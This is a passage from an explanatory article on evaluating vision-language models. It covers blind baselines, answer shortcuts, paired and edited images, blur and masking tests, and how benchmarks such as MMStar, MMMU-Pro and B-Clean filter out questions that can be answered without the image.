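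The 50 questions that the model got right only without the image may be lucky guesses too, or the model may have misread the picture when it had one. One question in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* is whether a musician could touch the orchestra's director without standing up. Without the picture, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered that the director was too far away, which happened to match the reference answer. Repeating the blind run helps identify such guesses. GPT-6 Astra passed 67 of the 522 tasks at least once in three blind attempts, but only four of them all three times.

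The 250 questions that the model got wrong both times provide little evidence about whether it looked at the picture. It may have misread the picture or lacked the knowledge to interpret it, or the answer key may be wrong.

The 400 questions that the model got right both times are the hardest to interpret because, as with the sledge question, it may have used the picture or general knowledge. It could have produced this table by examining every picture or by looking only when the text left it in doubt. Leaving luck aside, it could have relied on the images for anywhere from 300 to 700 of its 700 correct sighted answers. The gap shows how much accuracy the model loses without the images, not how much it relies on them when it has them.

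*Mirage Probes* looks for further evidence in the wording of the replies and in the model's activations. It labels a reply "mirage-like" if the model gives the same answer in similar words with and without the image. It then trains simple classifiers to predict this label from the activations two open VLMs produce when given the image. In one set of tests on matched pairs of replies, linear classifiers were right 57% to 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

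The activations therefore contain some information about the label. But a model that uses the picture may also give the same reply twice if the picture matches what the text suggests. The paper describes the label as only a proxy, and a classifier that predicts it can't show whether the model used the picture.

### Models that could ignore the context but did not

A high blind score shows that a model could do fairly well while ignoring the images. Ahmed and colleagues give a formula for how much training discourages this. Let *A* be the answer, *V* the image and *Q* the question. Compare the best possible model that uses the image with the best possible model that ignores it. The difference between their training losses is

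*I*(*A*; *V* | *Q*) = *H*(*A* | *Q*) − *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*)

Here *H*(*A* | *Q*) is the uncertainty about the answer for someone who knows only the question, and *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*) is what remains after they see the image. If the answer to a yes/no question is "yes" nine times out of ten, the image can remove at most 0.47 bits of uncertainty, compared with 1 bit when both answers are equally common.

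Training therefore gives a smaller reward for using the image when the text reveals more of the answer, but there is still some reward unless the image adds nothing. The formula does not determine which kind of model training will produce. Ahmed and colleagues expect models to lean toward the text, because the backbone language model is already well trained when the images are introduced.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this question with text alone in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it or does neither (neutral). The premise corresponds to the image in a visual benchmark, and in SNLI, the main dataset in the study, the premises come from image captions.

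People wrote the SNLI hypotheses, and the wording often reveals the label. The language model RoBERTa was right 70% of the time when trained on the hypotheses alone and 91% of the time when trained on both sentences. Chance is a third, so the chance-corrected retention is about 64%, which is higher than that of any of the three frontier models on MMMU-Pro.

To test whether the full model used the premise, Srikanth and Rudinger chose 300 test items that a simpler model had answered correctly. The simpler model either saw only the hypothesis or mostly matched words and short phrases. They rewrote each premise to change the correct label and left the hypothesis alone. In one item, the hypothesis was that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise contradicted this because she was walking the ox in a green field. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara,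 which makes the hypothesis true.

A model that relied on the hypothesis would give the same label as before and be wrong. The full model was right on 73% of the edited items without any training on them. Its accuracy was 90% when the label changed from contradiction to entailment, but only 42% when it changed from neutral to entailment. The paper's statement that accuracy was consistently above 70% does not hold for this last group. On 300 items from a related task, in which a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely, the model was right about 75% of the time.

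So the model usually took the premise into account, even on items chosen because they were likely to contain shortcuts. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that partial-input baselines are "agnostic warning signs". A high score is a reason to suspect that a model ignores part of its input, but it does not prove this.

The drop from 91% to 73% suggests that shortcuts still had some influence, though the edited items may also have been harder or more ambiguous. The result may not fully apply to VLMs, because RoBERTa learned this task from both sentences together, while a VLM's backbone has usually learned to answer questions from text long before it receives an image.

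### Patterns that need both parts of the input

A benchmark with a low blind score can still have shortcuts, because some shortcuts need both the image and the text. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built two versions of SNLI to demonstrate this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*.

For the first, they made three copies of each item, one for each label, and replaced the premise with the label, such as "Entailment". A model that sees both the premise and the hypothesis can read the answer in the premise, but a model that sees only the hypothesis gets the same sentence with three different labels, so it can't beat chance.

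A premise-only test would detect that trick, so the second version splits the label between two code words. If the premise contains the code word A, B in the hypothesis means entailment, D means neutral and F means contradiction. If the premise contains C, the same three words have different meanings. The two code words together always reveal the label, but neither does alone.

Feng and colleagues then looked for a similar weakness in the real SNLI. Their hypothesis-only model scored 70.1%, and they treated the items it got wrong as "hard". Adding one word from the premise, its last noun, raised accuracy to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the hard items. In one of these items, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the added word was "camera". Children smile at the camera in similar training items, so the model correctly predicted contradiction without the part of the premise that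 said this boy was smiling.

The extra word is sometimes relevant to the hypothesis. In another example, the word is "train" and the hypothesis is about a boy playing with toys. A train is some evidence of toys, so part of the 15% may come from sensible inference.

The same thing can happen with pictures. Imagine a benchmark of 1,000 yes/no questions about street photographs. Half of the photographs have a photo agency's watermark in the corner, and half of the questions begin with "Is" and the rest with "Does". The correct answers are:

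| | Watermark | No watermark |
|---|---|---|
| **"Is ..."** | Yes (250) | No (250) |
| **"Does ..."** | No (250) | Yes (250) |

The first word alone doesn't help a blind model, because "yes" is right for half of the questions that begin with "Is" and half of those that begin with "Does". The watermark alone doesn't help either. If the rest of the text contains no clues, even a text-only model trained on the questions would score 50%. But a model that has learned the combination can get all 1,000 questions right from the first word and the watermark, without using the rest of the photograph. The gap would be 50 points and the chance-corrected retention zero, so the blind test would make this look like an excellent visual benchmark.

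Such a pattern could arise if two teams with different habits wrote questions for different collections of photographs. A model would have to learn it from similar data, so the risk is greatest when a benchmark has a public training set.

In *Beyond Question-Based Biases* (2021), Dancette, Cadène and colleagues found less extreme patterns of this kind in VQA v2. For each training question, their software listed its words and the objects that a detector found in the picture, then searched for combinations that predicted the answer at least 30% of the time. This produced about 1.12 million overlapping rules, around 90% of which combined words with objects.

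One rule is to answer "tennis" if the question contains "what" and "sport" and the picture contains a racket. It was right for 98% of the 667 training questions it applied to, and for 99% of the 291 it applied to in the validation set, which the software had not used to find the rules. The rule gives the wrong answer if the picture contains a racket but the question asks what sport people are playing in the background, and they are playing soccer.

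Dancette and colleagues collected 63,298 validation questions on which every applicable rule gives the wrong answer. ViLBERT, the strongest VQA model they tested, scored 67.8% on the whole validation set and 39.2% on these questions. Part of this drop is expected, since unusual questions are probably harder for any model.

A rule about skateboards provides clearer evidence. It applies to 31 validation questions and gives the answer "skateboarding", which is wrong for four of them. ViLBERT gave that answer to all 31, while a question-only model never did. So ViLBERT was using the image, at least to detect a skateboard, but apparently without working out what the question asked. ViLBERT had trained on VQA v2. Today's VLMs train on much more varied data and may depend less on such rules.

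### Image-only shortcuts

Some items with low blind scores need the image but not the question. Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-modal Data Spectrum*, looked for these in 23 multiple-choice benchmarks. They took the majority vote of three sizes of Cambrian-1, an open VLM from 2024. For the text-only test, they replaced each image with one from another item. For the image-only test, they replaced the question instead but kept the answer options. Replacing both gave a random baseline.

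When given the wrong image, the models scored 35 points above the baseline on AI2D, 26 on GQA (a set of questions about photographs) and 11 on MMMU. When given the wrong question, they scored 41 points above the baseline on MMBench. Madaan and colleagues also found image-only shortcuts in SEED, MMVP, MMMU-Pro and MMStar. The developers of MMMU-Pro and MMStar had tried to remove questions that language models could answer from the text.

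Madaan and colleagues conclude that efforts to remove text-only shortcuts have often introduced image-only ones. This is plausible because a developer who checks only whether models need the picture will keep questions that models can answer from the picture and options without reading the question. But the study compares different benchmarks, not the same benchmark before and after its text-only shortcuts were removed, so the image-only shortcuts may have been there from the start.

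Only four of the 23 benchmarks seemed to need both the image and the text: MME, POPE, V* and a set of questions about COCO photographs. POPE and MME ask questions with opposite answers about the same picture, so a model that ignores the question can't get both right. Even in the COCO set, the models did well from the text alone on questions about the relative location of objects.

A model has to recognize something in the picture to use an image-only shortcut, but not to use a text-only one. A high score on MMBench is therefore some evidence that a model can recognize things in images, but weaker evidence that it can find what a question asks about.

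### The dispute over *Mirage*

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus draws much broader conclusions from blind scores. In *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, he calls *Mirage* "damning" and adds, "AGI this stuff ain't." (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with broadly human-level abilities.) He infers that architects, film editors and others whose work requires visual understanding are probably safe from automation until entirely new techniques appear, and that humanoid home robots should not be trusted.

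Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model on the public training questions of a chest X-ray benchmark, and it ranked first on that benchmark without any X-rays. This is Marcus's main example, and Marcus takes it as a sign that something is deeply wrong. The result does show a problem with the benchmark, but it doesn't measure how well VLMs see, because the model had no vision to test.

The blind scores of actual VLMs don't support the broader conclusions either. Gemini 3 Pro scored 36 points higher on MMMU-Pro with the images than without them. On *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, GPT-6 Astra scored 6.6% without the pictures and videos and 53.6% with them. Models that ignored the visual input could not make such gains. Even with it, GPT-6 Astra failed almost half of the attempts, and errors like these are better evidence for Marcus's doubts about robots than anything a model does without an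 image.

Asadi and colleagues are more cautious. They claim that current tests often can't distinguish visual understanding from inference without the image. They deny that models never use images, and they say they do not claim that all high benchmark scores are invalid. Asadi, the study's first author, does not think these models are blind. In an interview for Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings*, Asadi says that AI models "are very good at interpreting images", but also very good at convincing people.

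However, some of the wording in *Mirage* suggests the stronger reading. Asadi and colleagues call blind accuracy the "non-visual component" of a model's performance and the gap the "visual component". These labels are accurate only if a model ignores the picture whenever it could have answered without it. In the invented table, all 400 questions answered correctly both times would count as answered from the text.

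They also suggest comparing a model's typical answers to one kind of question with and without images. If the answers do not shift meaningfully, they write, the model is "by definition" not basing its reasoning on the image. But a model can use the images without changing its overall mix of answers. In the earlier example, 80 of 100 patients with the same history have pneumonia. Without the X-rays, a model might diagnose pneumonia in 80 patients at random and be right about 68 of the 100 on average. With the X-rays, it might diagnose pneumonia in exactly the 80 who have it. The mix of answers would be identical, but accuracy would rise from 68% to 100%.

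A model that makes up a missing picture can also use a real one. Ahmed and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave unsupported answers to 74% of questions with a black picture, but only 24% of questions with a picture from an unrelated field. It often responded to the content of the wrong picture but rarely flagged a black one.

The safety concern in *Mirage* doesn't depend on how this dispute turns out. If an X-ray fails to upload and the model describes one anyway, a doctor may receive a convincing report that is not based on any image. That can happen even if the model correctly reads every X-ray it receives.

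### Conclusions about benchmarks, models and rankings

| Result | The benchmark | The model | A ranking by sighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind score well above chance | Its text helps with many answers, so total accuracy does not measure vision alone | It could earn part of its sighted score without looking, but may still look | May partly reflect knowledge or skill with text |
| Blind score near chance, with few refusals | This model found few text-only shortcuts, but other kinds may remain | Most of its sighted score above chance depends on the image, perhaps through shallow cues | Is less likely to reflect text-only shortcuts, if the other models also score near chance |

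Conclusions about a benchmark become unreliable when they combine several models' results without allowing for guessing. Ahmed and colleagues counted the questions that at least one of five models answered correctly without the image. These made up 61% of the multiple-choice questions, but five models guessing independently would have produced about 70%. The figure for open-ended questions, excluding yes/no ones, was 17.5%, which is more informative because such answers are hard to guess.

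How often a single model answers without the image is a poor guide to how much the image helps it. In the same data, models gained less from images in domains where they more often answered blind (correlation −0.41), but this was mostly due to differences between question formats. Among multiple-choice questions alone, the correlation was −0.07.

Rankings are harder to interpret, because neither sighted accuracy nor the gap isolates vision. Suppose that two models can each answer 60% of questions from the image. One can also answer 20% from the text and the other 50%, and these are spread evenly over the questions that the image does and doesn't answer. If neither model guesses, the results are:

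| | Blind | Sighted | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less knowledgeable model | 20% | 68% | 48 |
| More knowledgeable model | 50% | 80% | 30 |

The more knowledgeable model has the higher sighted accuracy and the other model has the larger gap, although their vision is equally good. Dividing each gap by the share of questions that the model missed without the image gives 60% for both (48/80 and 30/50). This correction works only if the questions that are hard to answer from the text are no harder than the others to answer from the image, which may not be true of real benchmarks.

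A ranking can be right even when the blind score is high. If every model can answer the same questions from the text, those questions add the same number of points to each score and don't change the order. A low blind score also doesn't guarantee that the order reflects understanding. Dancette and colleagues compared two VQA models, BLOCK and UpDown, on VQA v2. BLOCK was 0.4 points ahead on the whole validation set but 1 point behind on the questions that simple rules failed to answer correctly. Its lead came from questions that a simple rule could answer. Most of those rules used the image, so a blind test would not have revealed the problem.

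## Tests that change the image

A tester can change what a picture shows instead of removing it. Suppose the lead dog in a photograph wears a red harness, and the tester edits the harness to be blue. If the model's answer to "What color is the lead dog's harness?" changes from red to blue, the harness in the picture must have affected the answer, because nothing else in the input changed. A blind run can't show this because it removes the whole picture.

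A model that bases its answer on the harness should also keep that answer when the tester changes something irrelevant, such as the clouds. If the answer changes with the clouds, the model is responding to the wrong part of the picture. Lotfinia and colleagues swapped chest X-rays between patients with opposite answers, where the model's answer should change, and between patients with matching answers, where it should stay the same.

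### Paired images in VQA v2

Goyal and colleagues used paired images to counter the answer priors in the first VQA dataset. For each question, software found the 24 pictures most similar to the original. A worker picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. If the question was "What is the woman doing?", the new picture had to contain a woman. Ten other workers answered the question about the new picture, and their most common answer became the correct one.

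If a question is paired with two pictures that have different correct answers, a question-only model gets the same input both times, so it gives the same answer and gets at least one wrong. If every question were paired this way and had one accepted answer, the model could score at most 50%.

Workers could not find a similar picture with a different answer for 22% of the questions. Sometimes the object in the question was so small that similar pictures did not contain it, and sometimes a different answer would have required something rare, such as a banana that isn't yellow. For about 9% of the questions, the most common answer for the new picture was the same as for the old one, so those pairs did not test whether a model used the image.

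| Model | Trained and tested on VQA | Trained on VQA, tested on VQA v2 | Trained and tested on VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48.2% | 41.4% | 43.0% |
| Similar design with the image | 54.4% | 47.6% | 51.6% |
| HieCoAtt | 57.1% | 50.3% | 54.6% |
| MCB | 60.4% | 54.2% | 59.1% |

The question-only model lost 6.8 points on the new test questions, and MCB, the strongest model with images, lost 6.1. Goyal and colleagues take MCB's drop as evidence that models with images had also relied on answer priors. Part of that drop may have occurred because the new pictures closely resemble the old ones and are probably harder to tell apart.

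The gap between MCB and the blind model grew only from 12.2 to 12.8 points. It reached 16.1 points only when both models trained on VQA v2, which has about twice as many training questions. Pairing the images did not make blind accuracy low, because a model can still get one question in each pair right by guessing the more common answer.

### Pair accuracy

Ordinary accuracy treats the two halves of a pair as separate questions. Pair accuracy gives credit only if the model gets both right. Ye and colleagues write it as

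pair accuracy = (1/*N*) Σ *C*ₐ*C*ᵦ

where *N* is the number of pairs, and *C*ₐ and *C*ᵦ are 1 if the model is right about the first and second image and 0 otherwise. A blind model that always gives the same output for the same input has the same answer for both images. The correct answers differ, so at least one of *C*ₐ and *C*ᵦ is 0 in every pair, and pair accuracy is exactly zero. This is true even if the model has learned every answer prior in the benchmark.

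The result does not hold for a model that randomly samples its answers. If a blind model answers "yes" with probability *p*, its chance of getting a yes/no pair right is *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25%. Testers should therefore turn off sampling or compare the score with 25%.

Pair accuracy can be far below ordinary accuracy. After training on the original VQA dataset, HieCoAtt scored 50.3% on VQA v2 but got both answers right for only 13.5% of the pairs. It gave the same answer both times for 59.9% of them. Training on VQA v2 instead raised the share of correct pairs to 17.7% and lowered the share of pairs with identical answers to 49.4%.

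### NaturalBench

*NaturalBench* (2024) introduced a benchmark made up of groups of two photographs and two questions, in which each question has opposite answers for the two photographs. To find photographs that are easy to confuse, the developers looked for pairs in which CLIP and BLIP-2, two models that score how well captions fit pictures, matched one picture with the other's caption. ChatGPT wrote the questions from the captions, and the developers kept a question only if two people agreed on the answer for each picture. The English part has 7,600 question-image combinations.

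The table gives ordinary accuracy, pair accuracy (one question answered correctly for both images), and group accuracy (all four answers correct). Its newest models are from the first half of 2025.

| | Accuracy | Pair accuracy | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 25.0% | 6.3% |
| BLIP-2, smaller version | 56.2% | 14.0% | 2.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 67.3% | 37.7% | 12.7% |
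| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 64.4% | 39.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 67.5% | 47.3% |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1% | 73.4% | 55.1% |
| People | 97.5% | 94.6% | 92.1% |

The developers also trained a text-only model, GPT-3.5, on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. Its group accuracy was no better than chance. The same procedure raised its scores well above chance on six older benchmarks, sometimes to the level of LLaVA-1.5 trained with the images.

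BLIP-2's ordinary accuracy was above chance but its pair accuracy was below chance, which happens when a model often gives the same answer for both pictures. Every question has two possible answers, so a model that repeats its answer gets exactly one picture right. The share of questions with repeated answers is twice the difference between accuracy and pair accuracy. For o3, that share is about 25%, and it got both pictures wrong on only about 1% of questions, so almost all its failures on pairs were repeated answers.

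Changing the picture can shift a model's probabilities without changing its answer. *NaturalBench* also reports scores when each model must give different answers for the two pictures, assigned according to the model's own probabilities. GPT-4o's pair accuracy rose from 65.0% to 94.0%, and LLaVA-1.5-13B's from 38.6% to 86.2%. Guessing would score 50% under this rule, since there are only two ways to assign the answers. The pictures usually moved the probabilities in the right direction, but often not far enough to overcome a preference for answers such as "yes" or "B".

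### Editing a single detail

Two photographs differ in many ways, so answering correctly on both doesn't show which difference the model used. Pairing a picture with an edited copy of itself narrows this down. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 197 pairs, each made up of a normal picture and a copy edited to change the number of something, such as an ostrich with three legs.

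The model counted correctly in 138 of the normal pictures but only 6 of the edited ones. For 131 of those 138 pictures, it repeated its original answer after the edit. The result was similar when the researchers reworded the question as an instruction to count. The hidden-evidence explanation doesn't apply here, because the third leg is in plain view and changes the correct answer.

The edits still had a small effect inside the model, raising the odds of the new count relative to the familiar one by about a third on average. Zhou and colleagues also trained small classifiers to predict the count from the model's activations at each layer. In about half of the cases where the model gave the familiar count, a classifier assigned the new count a probability above 50% at some intermediate layer. In those cases, the model had apparently encoded the extra leg but based its answer on prior knowledge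 of ostriches. These pictures contradict strong expectations, so the failure rate is probably much lower for ordinary pictures, where the image and prior knowledge agree.

### Blur and masking

Making edited pairs takes work, but software can damage the pictures in any existing benchmark. Zhou and colleagues did this for twelve benchmarks and tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-v1.6-7B on them. They blurred each picture at seven increasing strengths, until the outlines of objects were indistinguishable, and counted how often a model kept its original answer at all seven. A model that guessed independently each time on a yes/no question would do so in (1/2)⁷, or 0.8%, of cases.

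On average across the benchmarks, the three models never changed 32.2%, 28.7% and 48.1% of their answers. On RePOPE, a corrected version of POPE, overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%, but accuracy on the answers that never changed was 93.3%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that many answers scored as correct on the benchmark don't depend on the lost detail.

That conclusion is too strong for yes/no questions, because a model that relies on the picture for every answer could produce nearly the same numbers. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with 93% accuracy, saying "no" to half of them, and says "no" to everything once the pictures are too blurred to read. Its overall accuracy falls to about 50%, but its 500 original "no" answers stay the same and are still about 93% correct. This could happen in practice, since several VLMs answer "no" to every POPE question without an image. The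 accuracy of unchanged answers is also less informative than it looks, because it is the accuracy of those same answers on the sharp pictures.

In a second test, Zhou and colleagues divided each picture into 64 squares and grayed out a quarter, half and three quarters of them. They also ran the questions as text only. These results pool all 42,078 questions:

| | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-v1.6-7B |
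|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original picture | 65.0% | 68.1% | 54.7% |
| Accuracy, strongest blur | 37.2% | 34.1% | 34.8% |
| Accuracy, text only | 34.8% | 37.8% | 34.2% |
| Same answer, strongest blur | 46.9% | 42.6% | 53.5% |
| Same answer, text only | 43.8% | 45.1% | 46.9% |
| Same answer at all three mask levels | 48.1% | 53.4% | 65.0% |

The strongest blur gave nearly the same accuracy as text alone, so at that level the test adds little to a blind run. Milder damage is more useful for measuring how much detail an answer needs, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged answer can be justified when enough evidence survives. For example, a quarter of the squares may be enough to tell whether a photograph shows a beach.

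Models' mistakes can help distinguish harmless insensitivity from neglect of the picture. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) measured how sensitive six VLMs were to blurring a region of each picture. The models partly agreed on which questions were insensitive to blurring, with an average rank correlation of 0.40 across POPE and two other benchmarks. In three pairs of models examined closely, both models were most often wrong on the questions where neither was sensitive. If the blurred regions had been irrelevant, there would be no obvious reason for errors to concentrate on those questions. But the questions may have been hard for another reason, such as very small objects.

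### Deleting tokens and hiding objects

When Lan and colleagues deleted three quarters of the visual tokens in two models, the models lost only about 3% of their accuracy on POPE. Two others, Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma 3 12B, did slightly better with a quarter of their tokens deleted than with all of them. These results may understate how much of the picture VLMs need, because the researchers deleted the tokens after the vision encoder had processed the picture. By then the encoder may have mixed information from different patches, so the remaining tokens can describe parts of the picture whose own tokens are gone.

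Painting over the pixels before they reach the encoder avoids this. With three quarters of each picture blacked out, the seven models lost 14 to 19 points on POPE. They kept about 60% to 70% of their margin over the 50% chance level. That is a lot for a quarter of a picture, but part of an object is often enough to recognize it.

Lan and colleagues then targeted the object in the question, using only questions whose correct answer was "yes". They blacked out the object's exact outline, blacked out the whole rectangle around it, or had Gemini 3 replace it with something unrelated. The table shows how often each model said that the object was there:

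| Model | Original | Outline hidden | Rectangle hidden | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |

Blacking out an object along its outline leaves a silhouette, and the silhouette of a baseball glove is good evidence of a glove. Covering the glove with a rectangle removes the silhouette but leaves the baseball player, so "yes" may still be a sensible guess. Replacing the object with something else is a better test because the correct answer becomes "no". Qwen3-VL-8B answered "yes" 84% of the time when a rectangle hid the object and 34% when the object was replaced. Most of its "yes" answers with the rectangle therefore look like inferences about a hidden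 object rather than a failure to use the image.

The 34% error rate is harder to excuse. Some of these answers could be correct if the picture contained a second object of the same kind or the edit was incomplete, but a rate this high suggests that the surrounding scene often influences the answers more than the object does. Even when the answers stayed the same, the edits usually reduced the models' preference for "yes" over "no".

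### Captions in place of images

Replacing an image with a description changes the form of the visual information instead of directly reducing it. In *Seeing Is Not Reasoning*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave eight open VLMs questions from nine benchmarks, with either the image or a short description written by InternVL3-14B. In about a third of the combinations of model and benchmark, the model did at least as well with the description as with the image.

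This doesn't mean that a third of the tests can be solved without visual information. On CountBench, which asks how many objects are in a picture, the models averaged 78.6% with the image and 9.5% without it, but a caption recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. The caption evidently included the count, which another VLM had taken from the picture. Three of the nine benchmarks also had average accuracies below 8% with the images, and when both scores are that low, a tie gives little evidence about how useful either input is.

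A caption can also leave out or distort the detail that matters. One picture of colored shapes included a small yellow cube partly hidden behind another object. The caption described the cube as apparently cylindrical or rounded. A model answered "cube" when given the picture and "cylinder" when given the caption.

On MMMU, the effect depended heavily on the model. These accuracies follow from the ratios that Fu and colleagues published:

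| Model | No image | Caption | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.3% | 53.4% | 56.2% |
| InternVL3-14B | 49.0% | 53.1% | 57.4% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 49.7% | 57.9% | 48.6% |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 47.6% | 57.2% | 45.3% |

The first two models scored higher with a caption than without one, and slightly lower than with the image, as one would expect. The two InternVL3.5 models scored about 9 to 12 points higher with a caption than with the image. Fu and colleagues suggest that these models recall knowledge from their text training and that the image interferes. But the captions clearly helped them, so they could use visual information when it was given in words. The problem may be how they process images, or how an image changes the length and format of their reasoning.

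### Training with gray canvases

The same methods can test what a model learns from images in training. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry questions by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers and training makes the correct ones more likely. One version trained with the real diagrams, one with captions, one with no images and one with a plain gray canvas in place of every diagram. All four then took a test of 601 new questions with the real diagrams:

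| Training input | Gain over the untrained model (points) | Share of the gain from real images |
|---|---|---|
| Real images | 23.8 | 100% |
| Captions | 17.1 | 72% |
| No images | 13.7 | 57% |
| Gray canvases | 12.5 | 52% |

The untrained model scored 17.5%. With the larger 7B model, gray canvases recovered 78% of the gain (95% interval: 64% to 92%). The shares were similar on questions where the untrained model had already given a readable answer, so better formatting does not explain the result.

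None of the 3B versions improved much when tested without the diagrams. The version trained on real images gained only 3.6 points, compared with 23.8 when tested with the diagrams. So a model can need images during a test to show an improvement that it did not learn from images. For example, it may have become better at working through geometry problems but still need the diagram for the lengths and angles.

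Ye and colleagues used paired images to find out which visual skills had improved. In one set of pairs, a mark on a plot showed the model where to read a value. Training on real diagrams raised pair accuracy by 14.3 points, and training on gray canvases raised it by 13.8. In another set, the question named a point in a coordinate plot, and the model had to find it and read its coordinate. Training on real diagrams raised pair accuracy on this set by only 1.8 points, and training on gray canvases lowered it by 2.8.

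The mismatch was larger after longer training. In two runs of 400 steps with real diagrams, accuracy on the geometry test rose from 17.5% to about 44% and 45%, while pair accuracy at finding named points fell from 45.5% to about 41%. The longer runs also trained the vision encoder, which the shorter runs kept frozen, so length alone may not be the cause.

Ye and colleagues argue that training develops a visual skill only if the model needs that skill to earn the reward, so they built pairs of plots meant to create that need. One question asks for the *x*-coordinate of the point with the smallest *y*-coordinate. In the first image, the lowest point is K8, at (−1, −1), so the answer is −1. In the paired image, K8 is at (6, −1), so the answer is 6. Other pairs change which point is lowest, and a third of the pairs make a change that should not affect the answer. Without the plots, the untrained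 7B model answered correctly in 133 of 46,080 attempts.

The researchers trained the 7B model on plots with 8 and 12 points and tested it on new plots with 20 points. Accuracy rose from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 training steps and to 87.5% after 100. Replacing the test plots with gray canvases reduced accuracy to zero. At 30 steps, the versions trained on real plots scored on average 35 percentage points higher than those trained on gray canvases, which had learned almost nothing about finding the point.

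That last comparison partly results from the design. A model that trains on gray canvases almost never gets these questions right, so it receives little reward to learn from. A more informative comparison uses a version trained on the real plots with captions that often revealed the answer. It earned almost as much reward as the version without captions, but when tested on the plots alone it gained 12.0 points, while the version without captions gained 32.3. With the captions, it could earn the reward without searching the plot.

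Editing a picture can also leave an accidental trace that reveals the change. To check for this, Ye and colleagues trained four simple classifiers to tell the two versions of each scene apart. On the 20-point test plots, the classifiers did hardly better than chance. This rules out only the kinds of trace that those classifiers can detect.

Training only on the plots lowered accuracy on ordinary visual questions from 50.9% to 41.9%. When the training data was one-third plots and two-thirds ordinary questions, accuracy on ordinary questions was 51.9%, and the model still achieved more than 80% of the gain in finding points. Ye and colleagues have shown this only for coordinate plots, where a program can change one fact and calculate the new answer. With photographs, someone would first have to establish that each question can't be answered without its picture.

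## Removing questions that can be answered blind

If models can answer a question without its image, the simplest fix is to delete the question. Developers made MMStar and MMMU-Pro from older benchmarks this way. But some correct blind answers are lucky guesses, and a filter deletes those questions too, which affects both how many questions remain and how models score on them.

### MMStar: eight language models and a manual review

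In *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?*, Chen and colleagues built MMStar from 22,401 questions in six older benchmarks:

1. Eight language models answered every question without the image. They were GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and six open models with at least 20 billion parameters. The researchers kept a question only if no more than two of the eight got it right, which left 11,607.
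2. Sixteen VLMs answered the remaining questions with the images, and the researchers used the results to sort the questions into four levels of difficulty.
3. Three experts chose 1,500 questions by hand. They checked that each answer depended on the picture and picked 250 questions for each of six abilities, such as coarse perception and mathematics.

All eight models used for filtering scored below chance on the finished benchmark, MMStar, partly because of refusals but probably also because of the filter. On the six source benchmarks, these models averaged 40.0% when given two worked examples, while 14 other language models averaged 33.7%. On MMStar, the averages were 19.4% and 20.2%, so the stronger models had lost their lead. The filter was partly meant to have this effect, by deleting questions that models could answer from general knowledge. But it also deleted questions that these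 eight models had guessed correctly, so their low scores are weak evidence that a new model would do equally badly without the images.

### MMMU-Pro: a filter, more options and screenshots

Yue and colleagues required more consistent success before deleting a question. Four open language models from 2024 (Llama 3 70B, Qwen2 72B, Yi-1.5 34B and Mixtral 8x22B) answered each MMMU question ten times without the images. Each model had to choose an option even if it replied that the question required the image. The researchers deleted a question if at least three of the four models got it right more than five times.

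In one question that Llama 3 could answer, the task was to label the five stages of a virus infecting a bacterium in a figure. Only one option listed the stages in their usual order. Llama 3 replied that it could not see the image but that this option was probably correct.

Yue and colleagues then drew 1,800 of the remaining questions at random, 60 from each of 30 subjects. With help from GPT-4o, human experts raised the number of options from four to ten for most questions. They also removed 70 questions that had no clear connection to their images, leaving 1,730. Finally, annotators displayed each question on a screen and took a photo or screenshot of it, so that the question, options and figure formed a single picture.

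GPT-4o scored 64.7% with four options, 54.0% with ten and 49.7% on the screenshots. Random choice scores 24.9%, 12.8% and 12.4%. Yue and colleagues say the extra options make guessing less effective, but this explains only about half of the drop from 64.7% to 54.0%. Under the know-or-guess model, GPT-4o knew 53% of the answers and would have scored 59% with ten options. The other 5 points of the drop must have another cause, such as new distractors that are harder to rule out.

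The screenshots leave text-only shortcuts in place, but an ordinary blind test would not detect them. Withholding a screenshot also withholds the question, so any model would score near chance. A model that receives the screenshot can still read the words and ignore the figure. When asked to copy the text from the screenshots, GPT-4o produced text 92.3% similar to the original. To find shortcuts in this format, a tester would have to blank out only the figure or transcribe the text, as Dang and colleagues did with Vietnamese exam questions.

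### B-Clean: deleting whatever any compared model answers

Asadi and colleagues proposed B-Clean, a way to filter an existing benchmark for one particular comparison of models:

1. Run every model in the comparison on the whole benchmark without the images, using silent omission.
2. Delete each question that at least one of the models answered correctly.
3. As an optional extra, train a text-only model on the deleted questions and any public training questions, and delete whatever it can answer too.
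4. Run the models with the images on the questions that remain.

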